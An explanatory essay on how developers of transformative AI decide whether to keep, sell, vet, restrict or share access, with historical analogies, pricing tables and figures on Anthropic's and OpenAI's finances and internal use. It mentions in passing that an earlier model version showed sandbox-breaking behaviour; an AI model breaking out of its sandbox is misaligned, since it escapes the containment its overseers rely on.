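# Selling, restricting or sharing access to transformative AI, and who decides

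## What can be shared, and the choices open to whoever controls it

Whoever builds a very powerful and general AI system has to decide who may use it and who benefits from it. The builder can keep the system to itself, sell access to anyone who pays, restrict access to vetted customers or friendly countries, or try to spread the gains to everyone. Philosophers, economists, companies and governments disagree about which of these is right and who should decide.

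### The forceps and the seat belt

Inventors faced versions of this choice long before AI. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh compare two inventions whose owners chose differently.

The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in England, developed the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The instrument grips a baby's head and helps the attendant deliver the child in a difficult labour. *Childbirth's hidden revolution* (Banoub, Hill and Bonello, 2025) explains that earlier instruments could only remove a child who was already dead. The family told nobody how their instrument worked. They brought it to the house in a large carved box, blindfolded the mother, shut the relatives out of the room and had assistants sing and ring bells to cover the noise.

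The Chamberlen family made money from its forceps by keeping them secret. Doctors and instrument makers did not yet use patents, according to the Dittrick museum's *Secrets! The curious history of the Chamberlen forceps*. The family also tried to sell the secret. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen offered it to the French government, and a leading Paris obstetrician tested him on a woman with a severely deformed pelvis; she and the child both died. Later, in Holland, he sold the device to a Dutch obstetrician but handed over only one of its two blades. Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* prints a letter about papers from the family's old house in Essex, including a petition that hinted the secret would be disclosed if the House of Commons paid.

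The secret lasted more than a century. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar instrument that he had invented independently. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write that forceps became standard practice within a decade, but according to the Science Museum Group's *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps*, doctors commonly knew of the instrument by the 1730s but took time to use it widely.

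The Swedish car maker Volvo let every other manufacturer use its three-point seat belt design free of charge. Its engineer Nils Bohlin designed the belt with one strap across the chest and one across the hips, anchored low beside the seat. Volvo applied for a patent in 1958 and fitted the belt in its cars from 1959. Volvo Cars says it opened the patent immediately; Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* confirms the free use but seems to place the decision nearer 1963. It is hard to say how much income Volvo gave up. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* reports that the office was unsure whether the belt was new enough to patent, because another three-point belt already existed.

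Gabriel and Kasirzadeh credit the modern seat belt with saving 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States. One of their sources, Charles Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for the US road-safety agency, estimates that belts saved 329,715 lives from 1960 to 2012, including lap-only and automatic belts as well as Bohlin's. Openness alone doesn't seem to explain these savings. Some twenty years after Volvo opened its patent, the number of lives saved each year by vehicle safety equipment of all kinds rose from 4,835 in 1984 to over 11,000 in 1988, as American states passed laws requiring people to buckle up.

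The seat belt is weaker evidence for free sharing than it first looks. Nobody knows how many fewer cars would have had good belts if Volvo had charged a modest royalty, and the free design saved few lives until people wore it. The forceps case is stronger, because for generations other practitioners could not get the instrument at any price. Unlike AI, both inventions have little potential for deliberate harm. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept limits on sharing the knowledge behind a technology that can do great damage as well as good, with the gains reaching people through tools and services instead.

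### Models, weights and compute

Transformative AI means AI powerful and general enough to change most of economic and social life, as electricity did. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh take their definition from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who wrote in 1995 that these technologies have uses almost everywhere, keep improving for a long time, and prompt further inventions that add to their value. The steam engine and the semiconductor are examples. AI's generality also makes it difficult to share, because a system that can help one biologist find a treatment may help another make a weapon.

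The developer is the company or state body that builds and holds the system. Building starts with training, in which computers repeatedly adjust a huge set of numbers until the model performs well. The finished numbers are called the weights. Running the model means using the weights to turn a request into an answer. Training and running a model both take compute, the computing power of large numbers of specialised chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

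Most users have hosted access, which means the model's weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. The September 2026 launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* shows the usual channels. Selected organisations got the model first. Paying users of the ChatGPT app were to follow within days, and customers could also reach it through OpenAI's API and the clouds of Microsoft and Amazon.

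As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese and some months behind. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released but use internally for real work. According to NewsBricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*, Anthropic ran an unreleased model for 11 days in an earlier attempt to fully formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a job that its newer public model, Claude Fable 5.2, finished in 30 hours.

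### What a developer can pass on, and what it can take back

"Sharing AI" can mean several different transfers. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described openness as having many dimensions, each a matter of degree. For example, a developer can share its code but not its data, or publish its science while hiding what its systems can do. For a finished model, the most important transfers are answers and products, hosted use, the weights, compute, and money. The giver can reverse some of these transfers but not others.

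The least a developer can share is a model's answers and products, such as a translation, a working program, a list of security flaws or a new medicine. Nobody can recall these once they are handed over, but the recipient has to come back for the next one. The Chamberlens worked this way, as families paid them to deliver a baby and never saw the forceps. But a model's answers also reveal some information about the model. A rival who collects enough of them can use them to train another model, which is called distillation. Anthropic treats illicit distillation as something to defend against.

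With hosted use, customers can ask the model anything the developer's rules allow, but the developer can end their access by closing an account or switching off the service. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Customers lost access before the end of the month, and Anthropic restored it worldwide on July 1. Customers who lose access keep the work they have already done, but anything they have built that calls the model stops working.

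Weights are a file, and a developer that publishes the file cannot get it back. A licence may bind a law-abiding company, but no court can find and delete every copy. The file also does not include the filters that the developer runs around its hosted service. Bostrom notes that software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for the next, so sharing them takes little from the owner. Running a large model is rival, because every answer occupies chips that could have served someone else. Free weights alone are therefore of little use to a village clinic with no data centre.

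There is a case for treating compute as a separate thing to share. A developer or government can lend time on machines it keeps, and can stop lending it. Or it can hand over the chips, which are then held elsewhere, perhaps in another country, and it can get them back only if the recipient cooperates or a court with jurisdiction there orders their return.

Money is the last thing that can be shared. Recipients can spend it on food or school fees, and they don't need a computer or any product of AI to benefit. In practice, the payer can't take back a payment already made. A promise of future payments is as firm as the contract or statute behind it.

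A developer that can switch a model off can use that power if the model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought, but also to cut off a customer over a quarrel or on a government's order. It loses this power once it publishes the weights.

### Five options, and how they combine

The options differ mainly in who gets access and on what condition.

- Keeping: the developer uses the model itself and gives no outsider access to it, though it may sell what the model produces.
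- Open sale: anyone who pays the listed price and accepts the general terms of use gets access.
- Vetted access: only customers who have passed a check of their identity, purpose and security get access.
- Allies-only access: access depends on the user's country or nationality, and on that country's relations with the developer's state.
- Sharing with all: the developer or a government makes a deliberate effort to bring the gains to people and countries that the market would leave out, whether by free use, open weights, compute or money.

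Open sale should not be confused with open weights. A customer who buys hosted access on the open market gets no copy of anything.

In practice, developers combine these options. In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 for open sale and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. The two share the same underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), but Fable has stricter safeguards. They block requests such as writing code that exploits a security flaw, along with most biology research tasks, and an older Claude model answers instead. Anthropic restricts the full capabilities because people could misuse them for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Both versions cost $8 per million tokens (fragments of text about the length of a short word) of input and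 $40 per million of output, according to NewsBricks.

The two versions are also not sharply separated. Business customers who have not passed the cybersecurity check can still use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws, but only for that purpose. Anthropic can also change what Fable blocks. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor.

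A developer can also move from one option to another. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic let only a handful of organisations use its first Mythos model, saying that no existing safeguards were good enough. Less than three months later it released a version to the general public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. On the same day, in collaboration with the US government, it gave a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted partners.

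A company can both keep and sell AI by running an unreleased model in its own research while customers pay for a weaker one. Vetted access can also benefit everyone. Mozilla has used successive Claude models, including Mythos versions, to find and fix flaws in its free web browser, Firefox, and anyone who installs Firefox gets the repairs. A state could combine vetting with an allies-only rule, letting verified hospitals in friendly countries use a model while refusing equally careful hospitals elsewhere. Open sale can help fund sharing with all if a developer charges rich customers the full price and uses part of the income to subsidise poor ones. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh go further and accept ordinary market access as a way to spread benefits, as long as the price does not unduly limit use.

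### Benefit, access and a say

A person can have a share in the benefits of a transformative AI system, access to it, or a say over it without having the other two.

A Firefox user in Peru benefits from Mythos because her browser has fewer security holes, but she has no access to Mythos and no influence on who gets it. The mothers whom the Chamberlens blindfolded and delivered were in the same position.

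People also often have access to something without benefiting from it. Volvo fitted anchor points for rear belts from 1958, but took until 1967 to convince buyers that people in the back should wear belts. A company may pay for an AI model that its staff never learn to use. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh count a good or service as a material benefit only if a person is actually in a position to enjoy it. They cite a figure of two billion people with no internet connection, and even a free hosted model would not reach those people directly.

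A legislator who votes on whether a company may sell its model abroad has a say in who can use it, even if she never uses it herself and gains nothing from the sale.

A moral argument for sharing one of these things may not justify sharing the others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use five moral arguments to defend what they call the Central Claim, that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They treat any right to a say in governing the technology as a separate matter, though they think the considerations in its favor are probably sound too. They also leave open how people benefit, which could be directly, by using the technology, or indirectly, through a state or a share of the financial returns. A person could therefore accept the Central Claim and still oppose giving everyone access, because the danger of misuse is a reason to restrict who can query a powerful model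 but not who receives a share of the income.

People who receive only the benefits of transformative AI have no say in whether those benefits continue. Under hosted access, the developer can end them within hours.

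## Selling access to anyone who pays

Many businesses already buy AI through open sale. Companies that pay by the token supply most of Anthropic's revenue, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), an account of the finances Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 before its public offering. Steel and wheat companies also sell to strangers without asking how they will use the product. How far the comparison holds depends on what kind of good AI access is.

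### Whether AI access is a commodity

A commodity is a good whose units are interchangeable and which sellers offer to anyone who pays the price. Wheat of a given grade is the usual example, because millers don't care which farm grew it and farmers sell it without asking what the flour is for.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied business purchases on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software to hundreds of models, and on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sellers there charge separately for the text a customer sends, the text the model writes back, and any intermediate reasoning. They charge least for text that the customer reuses from one request to the next.

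A developer can refuse any buyer as long as it keeps its model's weights secret, so selling to anyone who pays is its choice. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but the chips to run them are scarce. Anthropic usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In 2026 its customers wanted more capacity than it had, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), and it had to buy another $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts at considerably higher prices.

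AI access does worst on interchangeability, because buyers don't treat one model's tokens as a substitute for another's. Demirer and colleagues found that models with openly available weights cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet handled less than 30% of the tokens. If buyers thought the models were interchangeable, hardly anyone would pay ten times the price. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the blogger whoisnnamdi concludes from the same figures that business customers care about much besides a model's intelligence. Another possible explanation is that the benchmarks miss real differences in quality.

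Programmers mostly choose models close to the best available, while much weaker ones dominate translation and role-play. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet line drew customers mainly from older Sonnet models and barely affected other companies' sales on OpenRouter.

More than 20 companies may host the same open model, which makes such a model the closest thing to a commodity in this market. Even so, customers don't simply go to the cheapest host. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host raises its price for a model by 1%, its sales of that model fall by only slightly more than 1%, whereas a wheat farmer who charged more than the market price would sell almost nothing. But the estimate relies on day-to-day price changes, and customers probably switch more readily given months to do so.

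AI access is more like competing branded services than a commodity such as wheat. A company that sells something distinctive can charge well above its costs, and a customer who loses the service can't replace it exactly.

### The case for open sale

The argument for open sale rests on four premises.

1. Trade spreads use widely, because a seller gains from every customer who pays more than it costs to serve them.
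2. The revenue pays for further work on AI.
3. Competition between sellers lowers prices.
4. Many users are a check on any one of them, so nobody gains an overwhelming advantage.

If these premises are true, a developer that wants AI to do a lot of good has a strong reason to sell to anyone who pays. The premises don't depend on each other, and the objections to them are quite different.

### Spreading use, and who can pay

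When a developer sells access to anyone who pays, a dentist in Lima or a shipping clerk in Rotterdam can decide whether a general-purpose model is worth the price. The developer doesn't know what they would do with it and doesn't need to. In September 2026 Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A year earlier it had just over 950. A committee would probably struggle to approve that many new customers one by one.

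The main objection to open sale is that access depends on what people can pay. It can exclude even people who would cover the cost of serving them. Suppose a task costs the developer $1 to serve, and 100 buyers would pay up to $50 for it, another 1,000 up to $10, and another 10,000 up to $1.50. In the table below, the buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay.

| Price | Buyers served | Developer's profit | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
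|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 for everyone | 100 | $4,900 | $0 | $4,900 |
| $10 for everyone | 1,100 | $9,900 | $4,000 | $13,900 |
| $1.50 for everyone | 11,100 | $5,550 | $13,350 | $18,900 |
| $1 for everyone | 11,100 | $0 | $18,900 | $18,900 |
| Each group's own price | 11,100 | $18,900 | $0 | $18,900 |

A developer that charges everyone the same price makes the most profit at $10. It makes $9 on each of 1,100 sales, but it shuts out 10,000 people who would have paid more than the cost of serving them. Cutting the price to $1.50 would bring them in, but the developer would give up $9,350 on its existing customers to earn $5,000 from the new ones.

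If the developer can charge each group a different price, it earns $18,900 and serves everyone. Economists call this price discrimination. It works only if the developer can tell the groups apart and stop buyers who pay less from reselling to those who would pay more, and if no rival offers the richest group a better deal.

AI developers already charge different customers different prices to some extent. Anthropic sells Claude in four tiers, named Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable, and offers both subscriptions and pay-per-use. Its business customers pay more than ordinary people do (Axios, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) develop a formal theory of such pricing, in which every token costs something to process and users differ in many ways at once. But Anthropic also gives contractual discounts, which presumably go to large customers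 with bargaining power rather than to the poor.

Scarce compute makes things worse for the poorest group. If the developer has enough compute for only 1,100 tasks, it will sell them to the 1,100 buyers who would pay $10 or more. The other 10,000 get nothing, whether the developer charges one price or several, because each task sold for $1.50 is one it can't sell for $10. Setting aside 100 tasks for the poorest group at $1.50 each would cost the developer $850 in profit. It could easily afford that, but it would need a reason other than money to do it.

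The dollar totals also measure people's benefit by what they would pay. A mother who lives on $3 a day and offers $1.50 to find out whether her child's fever is dangerous is offering half a day's income. A law firm that pays $50 to tidy up a memo may hardly notice the expense. In the table, the firm's purchase is worth more than 30 times the mother's.

Anthropic's revenue comes mostly from large organisations and from the United States, a rich country with about 4% of the world's people. Around 250 customers brought in at least $10 million each over the 12 months to September 2026, and five supplied roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*. In 2025, subscriptions made up less than 20% of revenue, and about a third of revenue came from outside the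 United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026).

Revenue is an imperfect guide to who uses AI. An American software company may buy tokens to serve users in Nigeria. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through distributors such as Amazon and Google. Free users bring in no revenue from access.

Still, ability to pay varies enormously. American firms expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that one in ten people worldwide live on the equivalent of less than $3 a day, which is under $1,100 a year. American firms therefore expected to spend almost twice as much on AI per employee as any of these people has to live on. The $3 figure adjusts for lower prices in poor countries, so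 the gap in actual dollars is wider.

### How fast prices fall

Supporters of open sale can reply that prices will fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill. They count the total cost of getting the answers, so a model with a low price per token gains no advantage if it uses many tokens. The cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

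Their clearest example is a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, a 750-fold drop.

There is little doubt that prices are falling, but the exact rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Developers may also train models specifically to do well on benchmarks, and customers save less than the figures suggest because they don't switch every time a cheaper model comes out. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists both among the limitations acknowledged by Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimates.

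A bigger problem for the reply is that these prices are for a fixed level of performance, and the best models keep improving. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the leading models of 2023 had dropped roughly a thousandfold, while the average price customers paid per token stayed about the same. Customers seem to have moved to better models as the old ones got cheaper. Prices also fall fastest soon after a level of performance first appears. Roodman and Bye find that the cost falls by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

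Under open sale, poorer buyers tend to get what richer buyers had a year or two earlier. How much this delay matters depends on the use. A nurse who wants a second opinion on a rash may do fine with last year's model, but a small bank trying to find the holes in its software before criminals do may need this year's if the criminals can afford it. Cheaper tokens also don't help people who have no internet access.

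### Revenue and the cost of the next model

Anthropic's accounts strongly support the claim that selling access pays for further work, because customers have replaced investors as the main source of money for its computers. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In the first half of 2025 the company spent twice as much on compute and infrastructure as it earned. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that a year later these costs took up 55% of its revenue.

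Anthropic is not comfortably profitable, however. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term compute, and also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. The company has promised to spend about $895 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, roughly a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

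Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, asks whether selling access could ever bring in enough to justify what investors have paid. Peterson takes the valuations from the latest completed funding rounds, $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic, and calculates the revenue each company would need in year ten for all its future cash to add up to its valuation. Peterson assumes that revenue grows at a steady rate for ten years and that a rising share of it is left over as cash after all costs, including taxes and new investment. Cash that arrives later counts for less, because investors want a return for waiting.

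The revenue each company needs depends heavily on the assumed return and cash margin. If investors want a 15% yearly return and the company eventually keeps 25% of its revenue as cash, OpenAI needs $1.32 trillion a year by year ten and Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion. With a 10% return and a 40% cash margin, they need $347 billion and $386 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualized, is about $68 billion, so it would have to grow roughly sixfold in the easier case and more than twentyfold in the harder one. In the harder case, about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash that arrives after the tenth year. For comparison, the analyst Azeem Azhar, in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, estimates that all customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026.

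These figures don't prove that investors have overpaid. Peterson considers the conditions demanding but possible, and notes that developers may also earn money in other ways, such as royalties on drugs that their models help to discover. But a developer that needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year has a reason to consider alternatives to selling access, including using its best model itself.

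A further objection is that customers may use distillation to build a competitor for much less than the original model cost to train. If this becomes easy, the original developer may not earn back the cost of its next model. Suppose that training the model in the pricing example cost $12,000. A developer that charges each group its own price makes $18,900, which covers the training cost. If a rival with a good enough copy then pushes the price down to the $1 cost of serving a task, all 11,100 buyers get a low price, but the developer recovers none of the training cost.

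The developer has some protection against copying. It can limit suspicious use, close accounts, and charge high prices during the months before a copy appears. Rivals also pay it for the answers they train on. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) lists how much revenue comes from these rivals as an open question for Anthropic's investors, because they may not last as customers. The growth in Anthropic's sales suggests that copying has not yet destroyed the incentive to build new models, though that could change if rivals learn to copy faster.

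Even if revenue does pay for further work, a developer that depends on sales will tend to choose the work its largest customers want. A quarter of Anthropic's revenue, for example, depends on five of its largest customers. People who think AI is already advancing too fast will not see more money for its development as a reason to favour open sale.

### Competition, and dependence on one seller

The market for AI models has become much more competitive. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. In three years the index fell from 4,558, about the score for two equal sellers, to 2,086, about the score for five.

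Du also tests for a change in the price trend and finds that prices fell faster after May 2024, which Du attributes to competition. This fits the timing of DeepSeek's V2, a cheap model with open weights that the Chinese company released that month. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a model like this can lower prices even for people who never use it, because once customers have a believable alternative, existing sellers have to offer them a better deal to keep them.

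Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war with Chinese competitors. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) suggests that scarce compute could stop any single company from taking the whole market, since customers it can't serve have to go elsewhere.

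Switching AI sellers can get harder even while prices fall, and low prices don't protect a customer who can't leave. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that as tokens get cheaper, sellers make their money from whatever makes switching difficult. For example, a company may have built its software around one seller's API, and its AI agents may have months of stored memory that another seller's system can't read.

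In any given month, more than half of the firms that Demirer and colleagues studied used only one model, and most of the others gave more than 90% of their work to a single model. This reliance leaves firms vulnerable if the seller changes its terms or stops the service. When the coding assistant GitHub Copilot moved from flat subscriptions to charging by the token, some users claimed that their projected monthly bills rose from $29 to nearly $750, according to R&D World. When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, customers could not regain access even by paying more.

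Defenders of open sale can point out that no seller stays on top for long. The leading model on OpenRouter usually holds first place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest market share at some point in 2025. Marketplaces like OpenRouter also make switching easier by offering many models through one connection. If necessary, customers can run an open model on their own machines. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the leading models in 2025.

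Large customers can also put pressure on the companies that sell access. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could leave at any time. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, called Anthropic "extremely expensive" and said Microsoft aimed to reduce and eventually eliminate what it pays the company.

Competition guarantees that other sellers exist, but how well this answers the worry depends on how easily the customer can switch. A firm that uses AI to summarise emails can change models in an afternoon and may not notice the difference. A hospital that has built its records system around one model needs a tested replacement before anything goes wrong, and paying for that uses up some of what it saved from lower prices.

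### Many users, and harm to outsiders

Finally, open sale might be safer because it spreads power. If only one bank, army or political party had a transformative AI system, it could gain an advantage that nobody else could match. If its competitors can buy the same system, they can respond with the same capabilities. Defenders can use the system too, not only attackers, as Mozilla did when it repaired Firefox with Claude's help. Open sale also narrows the gap between the developer and everyone else, provided the developer sells a model about as good as the one it uses itself.

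Letting anyone buy access doesn't give everyone equal power, though. A customer with $10 million can run a model 10,000 times as much as one with $1,000, and when chips are scarce the richer customer may take capacity that others wanted. Open sale therefore does more to balance large organisations against each other than to protect individuals from them.

The more serious objection is that, although buyer and seller both expect to gain from a sale, other people may suffer from what the buyer does next. Suppose one of the 11,100 buyers in the pricing example uses the task to cause $20,000 of damage to strangers. That is more than the $18,900 everyone else gains in the best case, yet the developer still profits from the sale. A buyer could use AI to break into a hospital's computers or, at worst, to get help with a biological weapon. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh want the benefits of AI to reach everyone,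 but they also think society should restrict uses that threaten human rights, such as surveillance by authoritarian states.

The risk of selling access openly grows with the number of customers. If one customer in a million wants to hurt people on a large scale, a developer with 1,000 customers will probably never have one, while a developer with ten million can expect about ten. The other customers can counter these ten effectively only if defence is about as quick and cheap as attack. This is plausible for many software flaws, since a defender can use the same model to find and fix them. It is much less plausible for a new disease, because a thousand well-meaning biologists with the same model would still need months to test and produce a vaccine.

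The usual reply is that a developer can sell to anyone who pays and still withhold some capabilities. Its terms can forbid harmful uses, and it can block dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who keep making them. Anthropic sells Fable to the public with such blocks. This seems a good answer where the developer can recognise a dangerous request. It is weaker where the same request could come from a security engineer or a thief, because the developer then has to refuse both, serve both or find out who is asking.

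Courts could also make developers pay for the damage their customers cause. Developers would then have a reason to take care, and would include the expected cost of harm in their prices. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI models could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that this could expose the company to product liability. But a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so for the largest harms, the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to be careful than the size of the harm would justify.

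## Keeping the strongest system for one's own use

A trader who finds a reliable way to beat the market normally uses it and tells nobody. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* applies the same reasoning to AI developers and predicts that they will start to earn money by running businesses on models they don't sell.

Suppose a model can predict from companies' earnings reports how their share prices will move, and this is worth $100 million a year to its developer if no other firm has the model. If the developer sells access to a second firm, both trade on the same predictions, prices adjust sooner, and their combined profit might fall to $60 million. If they split that profit equally, the second firm would pay at most $30 million a year for access. The developer would then make at most $60 million a year from trading and selling access, compared with $100 million if it had kept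 the model to itself.

Trading alone couldn't pay for AI development, though. The essay puts the whole industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year. A developer that captured a quarter of that would earn $50 billion, less than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

Most uses of AI, unlike trading, also stay valuable when others have the same model. If a hospital in Lyon uses a model to write up patients' notes, the model is no less useful to a hospital in Leeds. And a general-purpose model has far more good uses than one company can run. The owner of a shopping centre could open a bakery and a shoe shop in it, but usually leases the units to people who know those trades. Anthropic's thousands of large customers likewise have staff, data, licences and customers of their own that Anthropic would need many years to match.

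As models improve, a developer that keeps its strongest system for its own use is held back less by a lack of managers and specialists. A model that can run a business from end to end can do the work of some of them, although it can't supply a hospital's buildings or a bank's licence.

### Dividing compute between own use and sale

A developer can keep some of its compute and sell the rest. To make the most money, it should keep each unit for which *v* > *p* − *h*, where *v* is the unit's value in the developer's own use, *p* is the sale price and *h* is the harm the sale does to the developer by strengthening its rivals.

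Suppose a firm has five units of compute and five projects of its own, each needing one unit. The projects are worth $30, $20, $12, $7 and $4 to the firm, and buyers pay $10 a unit.

| Units kept | Units sold | Firm's total if sales do no harm | Firm's total if each sale costs it $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | $50 | $25 |
| 1 | 4 | $70 | $50 |
| 2 | 3 | $80 | $65 |
| 3 | 2 | $82 | $72 |
| 4 | 1 | $79 | $74 |
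| 5 | 0 | $73 | $73 |

If sales do no harm, the firm keeps three units for the projects worth more than $10 and sells two. If each sale costs it $5 in lost advantage, a sale nets $5, so the firm keeps a fourth unit for its $7 project and sells one. If the harm were more than $6 per sale, it would sell nothing.

The firm's best choice is not always the best one overall. Someone was willing to pay $10 for that fourth unit, but the firm gets only $7 of value from it. The $5 of harm is a loss to the firm, but a stronger competitor may benefit everyone else.

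How much a sale harms the developer also depends on the buyer. Selling to a dentist does no damage, but a rival laboratory may use what it buys to catch up. Even so, according to *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), Meta, which builds its own models, reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. Anthropic may accept the money because Meta could buy something nearly as good from OpenAI, so refusing would lose Anthropic the revenue without slowing Meta down much.

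Anthropic seems to divide its compute in roughly this way. Fintech Inside's *The Economics of AI Labs* reports that its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, has described moving chips between training, internal tools and customers, depending on where the return is highest that week. OpenAI made a similar decision in March 2026 when it shut down its video generator, Sora. The company said it needed the chips for coding, business customers and an unreleased model, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026).

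### Using AI to build better AI

For now, a developer's most valuable use of its best model is probably building the next one. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That is more than the average American firm expected to spend on AI per employee in the whole year. One researcher in ten used at least $23,000 a day. These figures probably overstate the revenue OpenAI gives up, since it might not find buyers for all that capacity at full price.

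OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The trades were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that the researchers value the agents highly. In another internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026).

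OpenAI estimates that the agents complete without help 79% of the jobs that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users. People still supply most of the ideas. The researchers who handled the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. Some described developing ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

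At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. On Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but with a lot of uncertainty.

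The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that, in informal polls, staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. A person who finishes her tasks 12 times faster may still have to wait for chips, experiments or colleagues, so the company as a whole speeds up by much less.

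### How far internal models are ahead

The gap between internal and public models can be large. In April 2026 Anthropic published test results for its first Mythos model while refusing to sell it generally. Mythos scored 97.6% on the US mathematical olympiad for school students, while Anthropic's best public model, Opus 4.6, scored 42.3%. On a hard test of software repair, the scores were 77.8% and 53.4%. The models were only about three points apart on PhD-level science questions, where there was little room left to improve.

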